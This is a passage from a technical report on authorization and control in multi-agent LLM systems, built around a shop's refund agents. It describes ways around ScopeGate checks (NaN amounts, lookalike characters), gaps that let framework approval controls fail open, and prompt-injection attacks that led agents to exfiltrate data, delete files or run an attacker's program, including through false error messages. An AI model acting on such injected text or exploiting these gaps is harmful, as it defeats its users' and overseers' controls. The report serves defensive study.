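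### How ScopeGate would check a refund

Mellafe Zuvic also wrote a control, ScopeGate, to fill the gap. It is ordinary code that sits between the model and the tools and compares each call with a policy that the operator (here, the shop) has written in advance. It has five stages:

1. Scope: the policy must list the tool.
2. Authorization: each restricted argument must have a value from a list of permitted values.
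3. Money: the amount must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. Idempotency: if the policy demands it, the application must have supplied an idempotency key, a unique label by which a payment service can recognise a repeated request.
5. Default deny: ScopeGate allows only calls that have passed every stage, and it treats an error in its own code as a refusal.

For a refund tool $n$ with argument values $v_k$ and amount $a$, the rule is

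$$\text{allow} \iff n \in T \;\wedge\; v_k \in A_k \text{ for every restricted } k \;\wedge\; 0 \le a \le L \;\wedge\; \text{key present},$$

where $T$ is the set of tools in the policy, $A_k$ the set of permitted values for argument $k$, and $L$ the ceiling. If the shop sets a ceiling of €100 and lists its customers' verified accounts, ScopeGate treats calls about order 4417 as follows.

| Call from the Payments agent | Result |
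|---|---|
| Delete the order, with a tool that the policy does not list | Refused at scope |
| Refund €400 to the fraudster's account | Refused at authorization |
| Refund €400 to the customer's account | Refused at the money stage |
| Refund €40 to the customer's account, without an idempotency key | Refused at idempotency |
| Refund €40 to the customer's account, with a key | Allowed |
| Refund €90 to the customer's account, with a key | Allowed, although the shop owes €40 |
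| Refund €40 to another customer's account, with a key | Allowed |

The last two rows are errors, and they occur because ScopeGate checks each argument separately. The set of refunds that the shop actually owes depends on how the arguments relate to one another:

$$\{(o, x, a) : x = \mathrm{payer}(o),\; a \le \mathrm{paid}(o) - \mathrm{refunded}(o)\}.$$

Here $o$ is the order, $x$ the receiving account and $a$ the amount. Separate lists and a ceiling cannot express this. They work well when the correct values rarely change, as in Mellafe Zuvic's main example, where a merchant has a single verified payout account. For refunds, the shop still needs a function that looks up the order, with ScopeGate running first as a coarser check.

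Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly, and that the policy stay fixed throughout a conversation. Otherwise an injection that corrupts the tool call could also corrupt the policy. Indirect use of a model's output is easy to miss. If the Reader copies bank details from emails into the customer database and the shop builds its list of verified accounts from that database, the fraudster can get an account onto the list by emailing its number.

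### The tests of ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default dispatcher ran it, but ScopeGate refused the identical call at the authorization stage. A companion test showed the same default behaviour in LlamaIndex. Because the call was fixed, these tests don't measure how often a model would produce it. A companion sweep of 27 models measured that.

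ScopeGate then blocked all 48 hand-written attempts to get unauthorized calls past it using changed capitals, invisible characters, lookalike letters, wrong types, altered tool names, odd amounts and missing keys. An earlier prototype had failed to block one of them. Its money check refused amounts above the ceiling, but the attack used NaN ("not a number"), a special value that computers do not count as greater than anything. The current version refuses any amount it cannot confirm is a finite number within the range. A shop that writes its own refund function could easily make the same mistake.

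In another test, the language model GLM-5.2 played the attacker for 40 rounds and received ScopeGate's reason after each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorized attempts. Nine other attempts were malformed, and two were harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed. Mellafe Zuvic also tested two cheaper models as payment agents, giving them a disguised request to change a payee's details. Both attempted the unauthorized payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate stopped every attempt.

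These results come from one independent researcher who tested their own tool with simulated payments and attacks they chose. Most of the refusals are unsurprising, since comparing a value with a short list is simple. There is much less evidence about how often the tool wrongly refuses legitimate calls. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main test, but a control that wrongly refused a quarter of such calls would still have about a one in eighteen chance of allowing all ten. A shop with thousands of customers and changing bank details would probably encounter more awkward cases than this test included.

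### Where a value came from

A fixed list also ignores where an argument came from. As *ActGov* (2026) points out, the same argument can be harmless if the user supplied it and malicious if it came from an untrusted email. Several other designs from 2026 take origin into account. With *AgentCap* (2026), a policy can allow a payment the user requested but reject a recipient the agent took from a document. Once the policy engine approves a call, it issues a token for that action, resource, agent and session, with a limited lifetime and number of uses.

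Before the task starts, *ToolFence* (2026) sets where each argument of a tool call may come from. An argument that carries authority must have a value that is either fixed in advance or taken from a specific field in the result of a specific earlier tool call. The model may choose the other arguments freely. In the shop, the receiving account would have to come from the result of the order lookup, while the model could choose the receipt's wording.

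ToolFence and ActGov use models in places where ScopeGate does not. In ToolFence, a model turns the user's request into the policy. Mellafe Zuvic's rule forbids this even when the model works offline. ToolFence's model receives only the request and the tool descriptions, so an injection in an email cannot reach it, but it could still turn the request into the wrong policy. In ActGov, an isolated model labels the origin of each argument and code makes the decision, but a wrong label would still lead to a wrong decision.

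ToolFence also suits a personal assistant better than a shop, because an assistant has a trusted user whose request shows what the agent may do. In the shop, the customer's email is both the request and the untrusted content, so any limits on the refund have to come from the order records.

### Where the check has to sit

Checking tool calls one at a time is not enough when the harm comes from a combination of them. In an experiment on tool chaining, Lazer and colleagues asked agents in four frameworks to summarise a deployment report. The agents had tools for reading files, encoding text and writing reports, and a malicious instruction told them to read a local secret, encode it and write it into the output report. Agents in all four frameworks read the secret, but they varied in how much of the encoding and writing they went on to do. Every tool worked as intended, and every agent had been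 given the tools it used. Nothing limited the agents' use of those tools to the task, which was only to write a summary.

A list of readable files would have protected the secret here, but a list does not help when each call is acceptable by itself. A hijacked Payments agent could split €400 into five refunds of €80, each below the ceiling. A control has to track previous refunds to stop this. *TraceGrant* (2026) keeps track by tying each action to an open task, to evidence for its arguments and to a remaining budget. The shop's refund function can do much the same by recording each refund against its order and refusing any that would take the total above what the customer paid.

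The timing of a check matters too. Containment held in the file-list experiment but failed in the redirected-link experiment, where the check was out of date by the time of the read. It failed whether the test application kept the check's result in the tool's state (LangChain), kept it in the graph's state (LangGraph), or had a validator agent send it to a reader agent (AutoGen).

Refunds have the same weakness. If the shop checks an order's balance and sends the money a moment later, another refund can pass the check in between. LangChain's standard agent can run the tool calls from one turn in parallel, so two refunds for order 4417 could both pass before the shop records either of them. To prevent this, the database has to check the balance and reserve the amount in a single transaction.

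The check also has to run after the model chooses a call and before the tool takes effect, like the approval step that stopped LangChain's agent in the shell-command experiment. OpenAI's *Guardrails approvals* describes a choice between checks that block the agent and checks that run in parallel with it. Parallel checks save time at the risk of wasted work, but a refund could already have been paid by the time the check fails.

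### Controls that developers can switch on

All the major frameworks let developers stop a tool call, but none of the controls below is active until a developer configures it.

LangChain has middleware for human approval, which works with LangGraph's saved state. According to LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the developer lists the tools that need approval, and a call to one of them pauses until a person approves, edits or rejects it. An unanswered call stays pending, so a payment made through a listed tool does not go out if nobody responds. Tools not on the list run without a pause, including any that the shop adds later and forgets to list.

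A developer can require approval only under certain conditions, such as when a refund is above €50. LangChain checks the condition again when the agent resumes, and if it no longer applies, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call. A condition based on the amount is safe because the amount in the call stays the same, but one based on the time of day or a running total might not be. Reviewers may also have a "respond" option, which is meant for tools that ask the user a question. If a reviewer uses it to refuse a refund, the tool doesn't run, but the model receives the reply as a successful result and may tell the customer that the money is on its way. In the mode that pauses each call separately, if a reviewer's program sends several answers together and one is invalid, the other calls may run while they still appear to be pending. Answering them again runs them twice, which is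 another reason to use idempotency keys.

AutoGen is harder to assess. Lazer and colleagues list approvals for individual agents among its mechanisms, but these are evidently not automatic, since AutoGen's agent read the secret file like the others. AG2, an offshoot of AutoGen, documents an approval step that a developer can attach to a tool. According to AG2's *Approval required*, the call waits indefinitely for an answer by default. The developer can set a deadline, after which an answer no longer releases the call. In earlier versions, the deadline defaulted to 30 seconds but never took effect. It is therefore worth testing any such control before relying on it, both by refusing a call and by leaving one unanswered.

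In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a developer can mark a tool as needing approval, either always or only when a function of the call's arguments returns true. The run then pauses until a person approves or rejects the call, as OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes. This also applies to calls from an agent that took over through a handoff or is nested inside another agent. But hosted shell environments do not support approvals. A reviewer's program can save an "always approve" decision, which covers every later call to the same tool in that run, whatever the arguments. If the shop's reviewer gave this answer to a legitimate €40 refund, the next refund in that run could be for any amount, to any account, without review.

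One of OpenAI's samples asks for approval to send an email only if the word "refund" appears in the subject line. The model writes the subject line, so an attacker who controlled the agent could avoid the check by choosing another word. Conditions on a payment's amount or account are better, because the attacker cannot change those without changing the payment.

Google's Agent Development Kit can run a developer's callback before each tool call, and Google Cloud suggests using it for authorization checks. If the callback returns a result, the framework skips the tool and gives the model that result instead. If the callback returns nothing, the tool runs. A callback that handles a refund tool but has no rule for a newer tool will therefore let the newer one run. According to Google's *Types of callbacks*, an error callback that returns even an empty result suppresses the error, and the empty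 result becomes the tool's output. The kit can also ask for confirmation before a tool runs, but Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* still marks this feature as experimental.

Microsoft Agent Framework runs tool calls automatically by default (Dev Leader, *Tool Approval and Human-in-the-Loop in Microsoft Agent Framework*, 2026). A developer can mark a tool as always requiring approval. According to Microsoft's *Tool approval*, the program that called the agent must then get the user's answer and pass it back in a new run. *Human-in-the-loop with function approvals in Microsoft Agent Framework* notes that the setting belongs to the tool, so the tool behaves the same way wherever a developer uses it. Microsoft's samples turn approval off for brevity and advise against doing so in production, but a developer could easily copy the setting and overlook the advice.

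*Middleware in Microsoft Agent Framework* describes middleware that receives the function and its validated arguments before each tool call and can allow or refuse the call in code. The tool runs only when the middleware calls the next step, so a check that crashes or returns before then blocks the call. With Google's callback, by contrast, a check that returns nothing permits the call.

| Control | On by default? | Can it stop a call? | Does it fail closed? |
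|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph approval middleware | No | Yes | Unanswered calls wait, but unlisted tools run |
| AutoGen approvals | No | Yes, if the developer adds an approval step | Depends on that step; in AG2, unanswered calls wait |
| OpenAI Agents SDK approvals | No | Yes | Unanswered calls wait, but unmarked tools run |
| Google ADK callback before tools | No | Yes, by returning a result | No; a callback that returns nothing lets the tool run |
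| Microsoft Agent Framework approvals | No | Yes | Unanswered calls do not run, but unmarked tools do |
| Microsoft Agent Framework middleware | No | Yes, by not calling the next step | Yes, for calls that reach the middleware |

Human reviewers need enough information to recognize a bad tool call. In OpenAI's system, a pending approval includes the agent's name, the tool and the arguments. For a refund, that might be the Payments agent, order 4417, €40 and an account number, which looks harmless even if the account belongs to a fraudster. The shop should show the reviewer the order record next to the request. The reviewer may take hours to answer, and the order may have changed by then, so the refund function has to check the order again after the approval.

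The shop must also control who can approve the call. Agno, another agent framework, leaves the application to decide who may access a session and its pending approvals, according to its *User Confirmation* documentation. If the shop puts approvals on an unprotected web page, anyone who finds the page can release the money.

### Should the framework set the rules?

There is a reasonable case for leaving policy to the application, because the maintainers of a general library cannot tell which tools move money, who a shop's customers are or how much it owes them. A built-in refund limit of €100 would be too low for a car dealer and far too high for a postcard shop. A developer can also put the strongest rule, the order lookup, inside the refund function, where it works with any framework and protects against calls from other programs.

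But a framework can require a policy without deciding what it contains. It could refuse to run any tool with side effects until the developer has either supplied a check or explicitly declared that none is needed. *Agentao* (2026) describes an existing runtime that does something similar. For every call, it decides whether to allow it, refuse it or ask a person, based on the tool, the arguments, the current state and a policy. Its fixed safety checks run before the ordinary rules, and a broad permission cannot override a restriction for a particular task. The developer still has to supply any rules about refunds, but the runtime can apply them to every call.

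Refusing by default would be an improvement, even though many developers in a hurry would probably switch the check off with a blanket permission, much as Microsoft's samples do for brevity. At present, a shop can leave its refund tool unprotected without anyone having decided to, and nothing in its code shows the omission. With refusal by default, someone would have to write the blanket permission into the code, where a colleague could find and question it.

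## What happens to a user's permissions when one agent delegates to another?

In many systems, each agent passes the user's full credential along with the task, so the last agent in the chain can do everything the user may do. Two older techniques, token exchange and macaroons, let each agent pass on fewer permissions than it received. They limit what a hijacked agent can reach, but do not stop it from misusing the permissions it still has.

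### One credential for everyone

Suppose a clerk at the shop logs in and starts the three agents. Her login produces an access token for reading orders, changing customer records and sending refunds, and the program gives it to the Reader, the Planner and the Payments agent. The usual format is a JSON Web Token, a short signed text that lists the user, her permissions and an expiry time. Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, explain that nobody can alter such a token once the issuer has signed it, so an agent that delegates with it has to pass on the whole token.

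The Reader still has no refund tool, but the refund service accepts the clerk's token from any caller. If the Reader can run code, an attacker who controls it may be able to find the token in memory and call the refund service directly. The service's log would then show a refund by the clerk.

Dantuluri and Sundi built a runtime on this pattern, in which all agents and tools share one broad bearer credential and a model decides which actions are acceptable. All four of their attacks on it succeeded, which is unsurprising because they built it without any of the controls that might have stopped the attacks. Both they and Veski's group describe the pattern as common, but neither counted how many deployments use it.

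### Instructions that cross from one agent to another

Separate credentials would not be enough, because an attacker who controls one agent can send instructions to another agent that has the right permissions. Lazer and colleagues tested this in three of their twelve experiments.

In the first, a decoder agent had no access to files or commands. It only decoded text, and the program automatically passed the result to an executor that had a tool for creating files. The decoded text was an instruction to create a file, and the executors in LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw did so. LangChain's executor also called the tool, but a decoding error had changed the file name, so the researchers recorded a partial success. Restricting the decoder's access did not prevent the attack, because the attacker needed only its output.

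The next experiment separated a planner, which could only read a maintenance request, from an executor that could run shell commands. The planner's free-text instructions passed unchecked to the executor. When the request was for a remote maintenance session, the planner produced an ordinary remote-login command, and the simulated shell ran it. When the request was for an outbound interactive shell, which would give an outsider control of the machine, the planner's command also reached the executor, but a detector for such commands blocked it at the execution interface, with similar outcomes in all four frameworks.

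The detector worked because that kind of command has a recognisable form. The shop could not rely on a similar detector, because a fraudulent refund looks just like an honest one. Also, nothing in the first scenario established whether the person asking for a maintenance session was entitled to one.

In the remaining experiment, a legitimate project summary contained a hidden delegation that specified an action, a target file, a justification and a claim of administrative authority. An upstream agent extracted these details and put them in a structured handoff to a downstream agent that could read files. Without an authorization check, the downstream agent in every framework read the protected file and disclosed the secret in its final report. In the status-report experiment, by contrast, agents opened the secret file but left the secret out of their answers. The handoff may have made disclosure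 look like part of the assigned job, although Lazer and colleagues do not test this explanation.

In the protected version, before building the handoff, the program checked whether the originating agent had the right to delegate the action. If the agent lacked that right, the program removed the action and the file path, and either withheld the file tool from the downstream agent or used a reporter without privileges instead. The secret stayed safe in all four frameworks.

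A flat ban like this would be awkward in the shop, because the Reader must be able to report that a customer wants a refund. The refund service must be able to identify whose permission a refund uses and for which task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls the loss of this information the transitive delegation problem. An orchestrator summarizes the user's task, a sub-agent receives part of the summary, and the sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the program but not the user. The tool can authenticate the call but has no way to connect it to anything the user authorized.

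### Each agent gets less than the one before

Under attenuation, an agent's permissions are those that the previous party in the chain had and that the agent's own role also allows. In a simplified form of the rule in Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*,

$$S_i = S_{i-1} \cap R_i,$$

where $S_0$ is the user's set of permissions, $R_i$ the set that the role of agent $i$ allows, and $S_i$ what the agent actually gets. In Muruaga's full version, permitted resources, action types and classes of data all shrink in this way, while the list of prohibited combinations of actions can only grow.

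For the shop, $S_0$ covers orders, customer records and refunds. The Planner's role leaves out customer records, and the Payments agent's role leaves only refunds. The Reader gets only a separate credential for the inbox. The Planner must hold the refund permission to pass it on, even though it never sends a refund itself. The refund service should therefore also check which agent is calling, using the certificates or bound tokens described earlier.

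The rule is sensible, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes it as an intuition that a few early sources share rather than a consensus. It also notes that nobody has settled how to express a task's scope precisely enough for a machine and clearly enough for a user.

### Token exchange

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a standard way to trade one token for another, also known as RFC 8693. In the shop, the exchange could work as follows:

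1. The Planner's code sends the authorization server the clerk's token, a second token that identifies the Planner, and the scope it wants.
2. The server validates both tokens and applies its policy. The clerk's token may include a "may act" entry that names who is allowed to act for her.
3. The server issues a token for refunding order 4417, with the clerk as its subject and the Planner as the acting party.
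4. The Planner passes this token to the Payments agent, whose code exchanges it for one that the refund service will accept.

The contents of the last token might look like this, with the signature left out:

```json
{
  "iss": "shop-authorization-server",
  "aud": "refund-service",
  "sub": "clerk-7",
  "scope": "refund:order-4417",
  "exp": 1791374460,
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "planner" }
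  }
}
```

The entries give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, the user, the permission and the expiry time in seconds. The outer "act" entry identifies the agent now acting for the clerk, and the one nested inside it identifies the agent that acted before. If the agents send the clerk's token without one of their own, the result is impersonation. The new token then identifies only the clerk, so the refund service cannot tell that an agent is involved.

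The standard suggests limiting the scope but does not require each new token to be narrower than the last, so that decision is left to whoever runs the server. Muruaga points out that recording a chain of delegation does not reduce the permissions passed along it. For example, a server could issue the token above with the clerk's full permissions and still record every agent correctly.

According to Jones and colleagues, the nested entries for earlier actors are also just for information. A service must base access decisions only on the token's main entries and the current actor. A rule that refuses any refund in which a certain agent took part earlier would therefore violate the standard.

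An exchange also doesn't create a lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the clerk logs out and the server revokes her token, the new token at the refund service may remain valid until it expires, unless the shop's software passes the revocation on. Short token lifetimes limit how long this can last.

Token exchange can record the original chain in nested entries, though the server decides whether to include them. *AIP* (2026), which proposes another protocol for agents, therefore goes too far in claiming that token exchange leaves no record of the chain. Records from different servers may also be hard to combine. The draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard has no common rules for preserving and validating a path across several exchanges, and proposes six profiles to supply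 them. Another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), proposes a consistent format for agents that act for users.

### Macaroons

With token exchange, an agent has to ask the server for a narrower token. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that any holder can narrow without asking the server. It consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature.

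The signature comes from a message authentication code, a short value computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the key can recompute the value, and nobody without the key can produce it. Macaroons use a common type, HMAC, and make each output the key for the next step:

$$\sigma_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, id), \qquad \sigma_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(\sigma_{i-1}, c_i).$$

$K$ is a secret key that only the refund service has, $id$ is the token's identifier, and $c_i$ is the $i$-th caveat. The token carries all the caveats but only the latest signature.

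| Step | Text added | New signature |
|---|---|---|
| The refund service creates the token | case 881 | $\sigma_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, \text{case 881})$ |
| The shop's code prepares it for the Planner | order = 4417 | $\sigma_1 = \mathrm{HMAC}(\sigma_0, \text{order = 4417})$ |
| The Planner's code prepares it for the Payments agent | amount ≤ 40 | $\sigma_2 = \mathrm{HMAC}(\sigma_1, \text{amount ≤ 40})$ |
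| The Payments agent's code adds a deadline | time < 10:05 | $\sigma_3 = \mathrm{HMAC}(\sigma_2, \text{time < 10:05})$ |

The Payments agent can add the deadline because it has $\sigma_2$, the key it needs. To remove the €40 limit, it would have to present $\sigma_1$, the signature from before the Planner added that limit. It never received $\sigma_1$ and cannot recover it from $\sigma_2$, because an HMAC key cannot be computed from its output. It cannot change the limit to €400 for the same reason. It can add the caveat "amount ≤ 400", but this would have no effect because a request has to satisfy every caveat.

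When the token arrives, the refund service starts from $K$, recomputes the chain from the texts and compares the result with the signature. It then checks each caveat against the actual request. In Birgisson and colleagues' procedure, the check fails unless the service can confirm that every caveat is true, so a misspelt restriction blocks a refund instead of being ignored.

A restriction applies only to later holders of the token. The Planner's code still has $\sigma_1$ and could use the wider token, or send it to the Payments agent by mistake, and the refund service would accept it. The shop should therefore keep tokens in ordinary code, where the models cannot read or repeat them, and have that code add the caveats.

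A caveat can also require proof from another service, such as a human approval for refunds above €50. To add such a caveat, the Planner's code creates a fresh key and puts two encrypted copies into the caveat, one for the approval service and one for the refund service. Once a person approves the refund, the approval service returns a second, short-lived macaroon whose chain starts from the fresh key. The Payments agent's code ties this macaroon to the original token so that nobody can reuse it with another token. It then presents both to the refund service.

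Macaroons are still bearer credentials, so anyone who steals one can use it within its caveats. Only the service that created a macaroon can verify it, because verification requires $K$, and anyone with $K$ could also forge one. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public keys so that any service can verify its tokens, but Veski and colleagues avoid it in their system because its tokens are larger and its operations slower.

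In Veski and colleagues' tests, narrowing a macaroon was about 30 times faster than a token exchange, and the whole system needed about half as many network calls and a third of the bandwidth. A central server still issues the first token and verifies the last one. If agents wait a second or more for each model response, the speed probably matters less than being able to narrow a token without contacting a server.

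### *Delegation Without Trust*

Dantuluri and Sundi ask how much of this protection existing frameworks provide. They consider four threats: a confused deputy, the theft and reuse of a token, an injection that makes an agent acquire or use permissions beyond its task, and a compromised sub-agent with overly broad permissions. They derive eight requirements from these threats and rate three frameworks and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that connects agents to tools and data on separate servers, against them.

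| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent's authority is traceable to a human's grant | No | Partly |
| Delegation can only narrow permissions | No | No |
| Credentials work only for the program that received them | No | Partly |
| Credentials are short-lived | No | Yes |
| Keys and secrets rotate automatically | No | Partly |
| Revocation promptly reaches the enforcement points | No | Partly |
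| A tamper-evident log covers every privileged action | No | No |
| Code outside the model makes the decisions | No | Partly |

They rate the three frameworks as vulnerable to all four threats by default. MCP is vulnerable to three and partly protected against token theft, because a token for one server should not work at another.

The ratings rest on different evidence because the researchers ran only LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification for MCP. AutoGen's "vulnerable to token theft" rating therefore means that the inspected code contains no protection, not that anyone stole a token. The MCP ratings are less certain. In a second table comparing standards, the same paper rates MCP's rotation and revocation as absent and its logging as partial.

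Their broker combines the two techniques. At each delegation, an agent's program requests a new token from the broker. The broker limits the token to the subtask, ties it to the receiving program and gives it a short lifetime. The tokens have HMAC signatures, as macaroons do. Every tool call passes through the broker, which checks the token outside the model and logs the chain of delegation. Revoking a token also invalidates the tokens derived from it, which token exchange alone does not guarantee.

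The broker blocked all four attacks that had succeeded against the default runtime, as well as eleven attacks on its own design. It also rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens. These rejections confirm that the signature check runs but show little else, because guessing a valid HMAC by chance is so unlikely.

To measure the damage a compromised sub-agent could do, the researchers simulated 2,000 delegations in an invented environment with 8,100 possible actions, each combining a tool and a resource. The sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions with a shared bearer token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. Both figures follow largely from the set-up, since the shared token permitted everything and the simulated subtasks contained 1.5 actions on average. A clerk's real task might need fifty actions. The more useful finding, which Dantuluri and Sundi also emphasise, is that the sub-agent's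 reach with the broker depends on the size of its task and does not grow as the company adds tools.

On a laptop, each decision took about 2.6 microseconds and each exchange about 5.4. These times are too short to include a trip across a network, but even with one, the delay would usually be small compared with that of a model call. The tests used no live model, and the researchers, who work for a company with a related product, have not built the broker into any of the frameworks. A stolen token still works for an attacker who can present the victim's identity.

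### What MCP authorization covers

The shop could put its refund function on an MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, and its rules apply to servers that communicate over HTTP. A server that runs as a local process and exchanges text directly with the agent's program should instead take its credentials from its environment, so several agents in one program may well end up sharing them.

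Where the rules apply, the client must state which server it wants a token for and must send the token with every request. The server must check that the issuer created the token for that server, and must not accept or pass on any others. The refund server therefore cannot forward the clerk's token to the payment provider and needs a separate credential for that step. The client must name its intended server even if the authorization server does not support this feature, in which case the shop should check what its tokens contain. The July 2026 revision also ties a client's own credentials to the authorization server that issued them, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

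The tokens are bearer tokens. The specification does not list token exchange among its standards, and it does not require an agent to give another agent fewer permissions than it has itself. The server can identify the calling client, but if the Planner and the Payments agent share a client, nothing in the protocol distinguishes them. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) points out that a deployment may involve a user, a host program, several clients and several servers, possibly in different organizations. MCP's rules secure the individual connections, and the developer has to preserve the user's limits across them.

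One feature lets a client gain permissions during a task. When a token lacks a necessary scope, the server should return an error that names the scope, and a client acting for a user should then request a new token with the old scopes and the new one. This avoids asking for every permission at the start. In the shop, however, a hijacked Planner with a token for reading orders could call the refund tool, and its client would respond to the refusal by requesting the refund scope. Whether it gets the scope depends on the authorization server's policy and on any person who has to approve, so the shop should configure that server to refuse the request.

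Many deployments have missing or flawed authentication, a problem that comes before any question of delegated permissions. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues, which found that over 40% of 7,973 live remote MCP servers exposed tools with no authentication. All 119 OAuth-enabled servers that Zhou and colleagues tested had at least one authentication flaw.

### A permitted refund to the wrong customer

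Suppose the shop gives the Payments agent a token for refunds of up to €40, without naming an order, and a fraudster's email leads the agent to send €40 to the wrong customer. This makes the agent a confused deputy. The signature is valid, every delegation narrowed the permissions, and the amount is within the limit. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker would allow the refund because it stops only misuse outside the narrowed grant.

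A caveat limiting the token to order 4417 would help, as long as the refund service also looks up who paid for that order. But if the Planner's model takes the order number from the fraudster's email, the shop's code will produce a valid token for the wrong order. The number should come from a record that the attacker cannot influence, such as an order that the customer selected after logging in.

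Veski and colleagues limit permissions before any agent runs. A small text-matching model compares the user's request with descriptions of all available permissions and selects a limited number that the user holds. It found every permission a request needed about 90% of the time, in under 20 milliseconds, including on a set of more than 3,100 operations. Compared with passing on all the user's permissions, it removed 99.5% of the unnecessary ones. A hostile request can still influence the selection, but only among permissions the user already has. This restriction gives little protection when the user's own permissions are broad, as with a clerk who may refund anyone.

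A macaroon's signature also doesn't prevent the Payments agent from presenting the same €40 token ten times, or the Planner from deriving ten tokens from one. The total would then exceed the limit even though each request stays within it. Muruaga's proof that damage cannot grow along a chain depends on infrastructure that keeps a running total, so that each agent starts from what earlier agents have already spent. For refunds, the order record can hold this total.

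Muruaga's system also keeps a history of the session to catch harmful combinations of permitted actions, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an email outside the company. He tested it by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the first legitimate one, so the results didn't depend on whether an injection could manipulate a model. On AgentDojo, a collection of injection tests, data theft fell from 75–100% to zero in all four domains. A declaration of the task's purpose, fixed in advance, reduced destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0% and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. The drawback was that task completion fell by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points, depending on the settings.

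Muruaga explicitly excludes detailed checks of a call's arguments, as well as the choice between actions that are both within the agent's scope and relevant to its task. In the shop, the agent faces such a choice when the customer who paid for order 4417 falsely reports that it arrived broken. Even if the token names the right order, the right account and an amount she paid, the refund would be a mistake. To prevent it, a person or system must judge evidence about the parcel, such as a photograph or the returned goods.

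## What can injected text do inside a group of agents?

A customer's email can contain a prompt injection, which tries to give the agents orders rather than deceive them about a fact, such as whether a parcel was broken. In a group of agents, those orders can reach an agent that never reads the email. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, text in a web page, a document or a database led groups of agents to start an attacker's program, send private data to an outsider and delete a file. Success rates range from zero to 100%, depending on the model, the wording and how the text arrives.

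A group of agents has the weaknesses of a single agent plus the two described earlier. Hostile text can reach an agent as a report or request from another agent, and a forged status or error message can influence which agent acts next.

### How a stranger's text becomes a colleague's request

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) followed an injection through a group of three agents running on GPT-5.2. An orchestrator could call one agent that queried a database of job applicants and another that sent emails and Slack messages. The user asked for a Slack message to Julie summarizing all the applicants. The database contained an instruction, planted by the researchers, to send the same data to an outside email address.

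Each agent had a defence that hides the results of tool calls from the model that plans the agent's actions. It worked for the orchestrator and the database agent, whose plans were the same with and without the injection. But the orchestrator then put the summary, including the injected instruction, into its request to the notification agent. That agent treats such a request as its user's instruction, so its planning model processed the attacker's text as part of the task. The notification agent sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the outside address.

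Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. One demonstration cannot show how often it happens, but strikingly, every agent kept to its own rules. Where agents lack such a defence, the injection could also take over the first agent that reads it.

The same thing could happen in the shop if the Planner copied part of the Reader's summary into its request to the Payments agent.

Adding an agent to check another agent's work may not protect against injected text. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which a user asked for advice on Python from a local web page that contained an injected instruction to delete a file. The orchestrator, running on Minimax-M3, assigned the task to one agent and verification to another. The first agent deleted the file and returned the advice. The verifier fetched the page itself, confirmed that the headings and topics were right,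 and also carried out the deletion instruction. The final answer summarised the page without mentioning the deletion. This is a single case, but any agent that checks a summary against the original has to read the original, which exposes it to the same injected text. A verifier doesn't need a tool that can delete files, and this one could not have followed the instruction without such a tool.

### A false error message

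The best-known attack on the messages between agents is control-flow hijacking, which Triedman and colleagues named and published in March 2025. Control flow is the sequence of agents and actions that the system goes through. The victim is the user. The attacker only places text where the system may look, such as on a web page or in an email attachment, and aims to run their own program on the user's machine or steal data.

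With a local file, the attack works roughly as follows:

1. The user asks the system to show what is in a file, and the orchestrator gives the task to a file-reading agent.
2. The file contains text that imitates an error message. It claims that access is denied and that the file must run as a program before anyone can read it.
3. The file-reading agent reports the error to the orchestrator.
4. The orchestrator takes the error for an obstacle to the user's task and tells a code-running agent to run the file.

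In a slightly simplified form of the researchers' notation, the sequence of actions becomes

$$A_1^{\alpha} \to \dots \to A_n^{\sigma(d')} \to \text{attack trace},$$

where $A_1^{\alpha}$ means that agent 1 takes action $\alpha$, and $A_n^{\sigma(d')}$ means that agent $n$ takes an action involving the attacker's document $d'$. Up to that point the system does what it would have done anyway, and afterwards it does what the attacker specified. The orchestrator is still trying to finish the user's task.

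Triedman and colleagues tested five systems close to their default settings. Three were AutoGen groups with different orchestrators: Magentic-One, which keeps a ledger of the task; a simpler one called Selector; and round robin. The other two were CrewAI's default orchestrator and MetaGPT's Data Interpreter. In the main test, a web page led the system to download the malicious file. The researchers used three styles of false error and two wordings of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60 runs per pairing of system and model. They modified the code-running agent to record the attempt and stop when it was about to run the attacker's program, and counted an attack as a success if it got that far.

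| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, round robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper's average success rates for the five systems, 45 to 64%, do not match the simple means of the figures above, which range from about 49 to 77%. For AutoGen, the paper seems to have swapped the averages for web pages and local files. The figures for individual models are therefore safer to use.

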